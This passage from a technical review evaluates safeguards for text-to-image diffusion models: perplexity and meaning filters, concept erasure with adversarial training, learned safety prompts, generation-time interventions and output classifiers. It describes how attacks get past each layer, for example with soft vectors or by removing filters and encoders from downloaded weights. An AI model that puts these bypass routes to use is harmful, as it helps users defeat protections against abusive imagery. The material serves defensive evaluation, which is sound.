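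A longer list would close some of these gaps but cause more false refusals. To stop every indirect description of a rooster, a provider might have to block "farm", "red" and "feather", which would also stop people from generating images of barns, fire engines and pillows.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) concludes from attacks on erased models that developers need stronger prompt filters. One candidate is a detector of improbable text, which uses a language model to calculate the prompt's perplexity:

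$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left[-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p(w_k \mid w_1, \dots, w_{k-1})\right]$$

Here $w_k$ is the $k$-th of the prompt's $n$ tokens. If eight unrelated word fragments each have a probability of 1 in 100,000, their perplexity is 100,000. An ordinary sentence whose tokens each have a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20. The detector can therefore easily catch the garbled prompts that PEZ often produces from scratch.

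A perplexity filter has more trouble with a few odd tokens in a normal sentence. Adding three such tokens to a 20-token sentence raises its perplexity from 20 to about 61. Many people write image prompts as lists of subjects and styles, which might have a perplexity of 100. Any threshold low enough to catch the altered sentence would also block such a harmless list. Scoring short stretches of text separately would expose the odd tokens, but also flag unusual names, foreign words and typing errors.

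Fluent prompts evade this kind of detector completely, so a filter also has to check meaning. When Ma and colleagues tried to write innocent-looking prompts for one harmful category, 54.8% passed OpenAI's moderation service. Blocking the rest is useful, but the attacker also learns from each refusal which wording to avoid.

### Training the model against adversarial prompts

Adversarial training attacks the model while it is learning to suppress a concept. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, call their version AdvUnlearn. It alternates between finding an adversarial prompt $c^*$ for the current model and changing the weights $\theta$ to erase what that prompt produces:

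$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{erase}}(\theta, c^*) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tilde c) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, t, \tilde c)\rVert^2\right]$$

$$c^* = \arg\min_{c'} L_{\text{P4D}}(\theta, c')$$

$L_{\text{erase}}$ and $L_{\text{P4D}}$ are the losses of Erased Stable Diffusion and P4D. The term with $\gamma$ protects ordinary image quality by keeping the new model's predictions close to those of the original weights $\theta_0$ for harmless prompts $\tilde c$. The researchers used 243 such prompts, each "a photo of" followed by an object, after a language model had removed any related to the target.

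The harmless prompts were essential for preserving image quality. In a test on one harmful category, applying the ordinary erasure loss to the text encoder alone reduced UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate to 3.5%, but image quality fell sharply, with FID rising from 16.7 to 59.1. Applying AdvUnlearn to the text encoder kept FID at 19.3, though 21.1% of attacks succeeded. Applying it to the denoiser gave a similar FID of 19.9, but 64.8% of attacks succeeded.

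For harmless targets, the researchers chose prompts that always produced the concept on the original model. They then ran UnlearnDiffAtk on each protected model and measured FID on 10,000 ordinary prompts.

| Model | Church: attack success | Church: FID | Van Gogh: attack success | Van Gogh: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% | 16.70 | 100% | 16.70 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 60% | 20.95 | 36% | 18.71 |
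| ScissorHands | 6% | 68.02 | not tested | not tested |
| AdvUnlearn | 6% | 18.06 | 2% | 16.96 |

ScissorHands, another erasure method, is as robust as AdvUnlearn for churches but badly damages ordinary images, so AdvUnlearn's lower FID is a better reason to prefer it than its robustness. AdvUnlearn only slightly lowered a score of similarity between prompts and images, from 0.311 to 0.305 for the church model and 0.308 for the Van Gogh model.

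The test of AdvUnlearn was partly adaptive. UnlearnDiffAtk had access to the protected model's gradients and used a different loss from the one in training. The researchers also tried other attacks, including PEZ and the soft vectors of Pham and colleagues.

| Attack | Van Gogh | Church | Parachute | Tench | Garbage truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 2% | 6% | 14% | 4% | 8% |
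| Soft vector | 28% | 36% | 48% | 24% | 44% |

AdvUnlearn therefore protects well against the typed prompts in this test, but much less well against someone who can enter vectors directly. Testing with PEZ alone would have made the model seem almost perfectly safe. Part of the soft vector's success, however, may come from the information it carries about its reference pictures.

AdvUnlearn uses 1,000 training iterations, each with 30 attack steps. At 79 seconds per iteration on an Nvidia RTX A6000, training takes about 22 hours. Using one attack step per iteration cuts this to about 3.4 hours but raises UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate in the harmful category from 21.1% to 28.9%.

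The finished text encoder also works in related models without further training. In the same harmful category, it lowered the attack success rate from 95.7% to 16.2% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 90.1% to 61.3% on DreamShaper, a customised model. A provider would need to test the encoder with each model separately.

RECE is much faster because it calculates its attack and its repair directly, without gradient descent. It changes the cross-attention matrices that turn text features into keys and values. An initial edit makes the concept's feature vector $c$ behave like a harmless one, such as that of an empty prompt. RECE then looks for a vector $c'$ that makes the edited matrices give the old output:

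$$\min_{c'} \sum_i \lVert W_i^{\text{new}} c' - W_i^{\text{old}} c\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert c'\rVert^2$$

If the matrix were a single number that the edit had reduced from 2 to 0.5, and the concept vector were 1, the original output would have been 2. Without the $\lambda$ term, RECE would find $c' = 4$, because 0.5 × 4 restores that output. It would then edit the matrix again to block that vector, and could repeat the process. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it would find a $c'$ of about 2.9. Gong and colleagues added this penalty because blocking the vectors found without it severely damaged unrelated images.

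RECE takes about three seconds. With ordinary prompts in one harmful category, it reduced the number of detected features from 646 to 66 across 4,703 images, while Erased Stable Diffusion reduced it to 121. RECE's FID was 2.82, and its prompt similarity fell from 31.33 to 30.95. The FID can't be compared with AdvUnlearn's 18.06, because Gong and colleagues measured the distance to the original model's images, while AdvUnlearn's evaluation used real photographs.

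Ordinary prompts don't test robustness. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, RECE resisted UnlearnDiffAtk well, but textual inversion still recovered the erased concept in 58.2% of cases. RECE blocks vectors that imitate the old keys and values as closely as possible. Textual inversion optimises through the whole denoiser, so it can probably find vectors that produce the object another way.

STEREO first alternates between erasing the concept and using textual inversion to find vectors that bring it back. It then returns to the original weights and erases the concept once, using the collected vectors together with prompts that protect other content. In the same comparison, STEREO resisted both UnlearnDiffAtk and textual inversion, but its accuracy on unrelated concepts was about 19 percentage points lower than RECE's.

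*SuMa* also reports that STEREO withstands soft vectors but reduces image quality, and that another adversarially trained method, *R.A.C.E* (2024), remains vulnerable to them. *SuMa* tries to limit the loss of image quality by mapping an erased concept onto a close neighbour, such as a garbage truck onto a semi-trailer truck. It claims robustness comparable to STEREO's with better image quality.

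None of these erasure methods refuses a prompt, so their equivalent of a false refusal is a bad picture of something the user was allowed to request. An average score over everyday prompts can hide this, because few of them involve concepts closely related to the erased one. Tests should include such concepts, for example chapels if churches were erased, or Impressionist landscapes if Van Gogh was.

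### Learned safety prompts

*PromptGuard* (2025) uses soft-prompt optimisation as a defence. It optimises a vector that steers images away from unsafe content, then adds this vector to each user's prompt. The paper calls the vector a safety pseudoword and compares it to a chatbot's system prompt. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged and runs no extra network during generation.

The PromptGuard paper compares its method with eight other defences and reports unsafe-image rates as low as 5.84% with one automatic judge and 6.18% with another. It also reports that PromptGuard is 3.8 times as efficient as earlier moderation methods. The agreement between the judges is reassuring, but these rates don't show how well PromptGuard would withstand an adaptive attacker. Testing that would require running the whole search with PromptGuard's pseudoword in place, so that the search could find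 tokens that counteract it. The test should also measure how much the pseudoword changes the images produced from harmless prompts, since it is added to those too.

### Intervening during generation

*DTVI* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2026) corrects both the text features and the denoiser's cross-attention features. For the text features, it trains a linear classifier on unsafe prompts to distinguish categories of harm. This gives one direction for each category, and the method subtracts the part of each text feature that points in those directions. If a text feature is (3, 4) and the harmful direction is (0, 1), subtraction leaves (3, 0). The method then restores the feature's original length, here giving (5, 0), and subtracts a further correction based on the average difference between unsafe prompts and matching safe ones. It limits the total change to the text features to 10% of their original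 length. In the denoiser, it compares the features that safe and unsafe prompts produce, and weakens the part that points towards the unsafe ones.

The limit on the text correction largely determines the trade-off between defence success and FID. Raising the limit increased the defence success rate from 68.4% to 92.9% but worsened FID from 15.4 to 27.7. Increasing the strength of the correction beyond a certain point made almost no difference. Tan and colleagues conclude that the correction was already strong enough, although the limit may also have prevented stronger corrections from taking effect.

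The defence success rate is the percentage reduction in unsafe images relative to the unprotected model. A reduction from 160 unsafe images to 4 gives a rate of 97.5%, and so does a reduction from 80 to 2, so a provider can't work out from the rate alone how often its model will still fail.

Tan and colleagues tested DTVI on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with between 151 and 200 prompts from each of four attacks.

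| Defence | SneakyPrompt | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | FID on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion (maximum) | 87.5% | 43.1% | 52.3% | 50.0% | 24.87 |
| SafeRedir | 96.2% | 88.3% | 93.0% | not applicable | 4.43 |
| DTVI | 98.8% | 97.5% | 86.7% | 62.4% | 20.54 |

The researchers reproduced the SneakyPrompt attack but took the other prompts from public collections. They report no attack designed with knowledge of DTVI, so the high rates may not hold against one. Correcting the text alone stopped only 27.0% of the P4D images, compared with 68.8% for correcting the denoiser's features alone. Optimised prompts evidently often get past a correction based on ordinary unsafe sentences.

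DTVI doesn't refuse any requests, but it alters all of them. It also adds computation at every denoising step, which Tan and colleagues list as a limitation without reporting how much time it adds. SafeRedir, another recent defence, has a far lower FID than DTVI. It changes a prompt only if its detector classifies the prompt as unsafe, which leaves most ordinary images unchanged but gives no protection against attacks that evade the detector.

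In the same study, some safeguards that change the weights did worse than no safeguard. On ordinary unsafe prompts, Erased Stable Diffusion had a defence success rate of −12.3%. A rise from 73 unsafe images to 82, for example, would give that rate and could be due to chance. People checked 68 of this model's images that had contributed to the negative rates and confirmed that 45 were unsafe. Some of the harm was therefore real, but the automatic judge was wrong about a third of the time in these selected cases.

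*GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) repairs pictures before they are finished. A network trained to recognise two kinds of harmful content examines the picture during the last denoising steps. If it finds a problem, another model redraws the affected area in five ways. The system keeps the best version that improves the safety score and meets minimum standards for image quality and agreement with the prompt. If no version qualifies, it leaves the picture unchanged.

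The tests used five black-box attacks. The attack success rates without GuardPaint come from an existing benchmark. The last column below gives the relative reduction for comparison with DTVI.

| Model | Attack | Success without GuardPaint | Success with GuardPaint | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DACA | 8.25% | 1.94% | 76% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SneakyPrompt | 7.00% | 1.79% | 74% |
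| SDXL | MMA-Diffusion | 5.25% | 3.92% | 25% |
| FLUX.1-dev | MMA-Diffusion | 4.25% | 2.44% | 43% |
| FLUX.1-dev | SneakyPrompt | 8.25% | 6.99% | 15% |

Dhoot and colleagues describe the SDXL result as near zero, but three quarters of the attacks that had worked before still worked. The results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 are much stronger. The redrawing model comes from the same family, which may help. However, the researchers also found that FLUX could partly overwrite a repair in the remaining steps.

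The auditor correctly classified 97% of safe images and 78% to 89% of harmful ones, depending on the category. These figures are probably too high. Another model labelled the images, and the researchers removed those near that model's decision threshold before making the test set, which excluded many of the hardest cases.

A false alarm leads to an unnecessary repair attempt instead of a refusal. Each repair adds about 7 to 8 seconds per audited step on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and about 20 seconds on FLUX. With two audited steps, one FLUX image could take about 40 seconds longer. None of the five attacks targeted the auditor, and Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew how it worked might evade it.

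### Checking the finished picture

A classifier applied to the finished image doesn't depend on the prompt, but it still has to recognise harmful content. A model that judges attacks can also serve as a filter, so the figures from Ma and colleagues apply here too. Gemma 3 flagged 58.7% of their attempts on FLUX and SafeSearch only 1.2%, so a service relying on SafeSearch would have let through most of what Gemma 3 flagged. However, SafeSearch covers fewer categories, and the lower human ratings suggest that Gemma 3 may flag too much.

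Even a fairly accurate filter can produce mostly false refusals when harmful images are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 generated images are harmful, a filter that catches 78% of harmful images and wrongly flags 3% of safe ones will block 78 harmful images and 2,997 safe ones. Only about one refusal in 40 is then correct. Raising the threshold would reduce false refusals but let more harmful images through, so a provider should report both the detection rate and the false-positive rate at the threshold it uses.

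An adaptive test must also include the filter. A prompt found without it might produce an obvious example of prohibited content that the filter blocks, while another prompt produces a less typical image that passes. The developer can look for this weakness by scoring each attempt after all the safeguards have acted. Testing each layer separately and multiplying the failure rates assumes that the layers fail independently, but an attacker would look for prompts that pass through all of them.

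### Public weights and hosted services

Gong and colleagues point out that users can bypass output filters and altered guidance when the code and weights are public. The same applies to any other layer that users can remove without having to repair the model afterwards.

| Safeguard | On a hosted service | After someone downloads the model |
|---|---|---|
| Word list or text classifier | Checks every request | The user can leave it out |
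| PromptGuard | Adds its vector to every prompt | The user can omit the vector |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, DTVI or GuardPaint | Acts on every generation | The user can run the ordinary generation code |
| AdvUnlearn's text encoder | Processes every prompt | The user can put the original CLIP encoder back |
| Erasure in the denoiser, including RECE and STEREO | Remains in use | Remains, but the user can enter soft prompts or retrain the model |
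| Filtered training data | Limits what the model learned | Still limits it, until the user trains the model on other images |
| Finished-image classifier | Checks every picture | The user can switch it off |

When a hosted service uses AdvUnlearn, users can type tokens but can't enter vectors, so UnlearnDiffAtk's success rates of 2% to 14% are more relevant for objects and styles. These rates may overstate the risk, because the attack uses gradients that outsiders wouldn't have. On a downloaded model, an attacker can use soft vectors, which reached success rates of 24% to 48%, but doesn't need to, because replacing the protected text encoder with the public original removes the defence completely.

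For a model with public weights, erasing the concept from the denoiser and filtering the training data are therefore the main safeguards left. They can stop casual users and make misuse take more work, but they can't prevent a determined user from training the concept back in. To estimate this risk, a developer should measure how many images and how much computation the retraining takes, as well as how often adversarial prompts succeed.

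A hosted service can combine all the layers of defence and also limit how often each user can try. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 87% over 100 attempts and 18% over ten. The provider can count blocked requests, suspend accounts that keep triggering the filters, and add newly discovered prompts to its tests. These measures require the provider to control the computers running the model, so they don't apply when the same model runs elsewhere.
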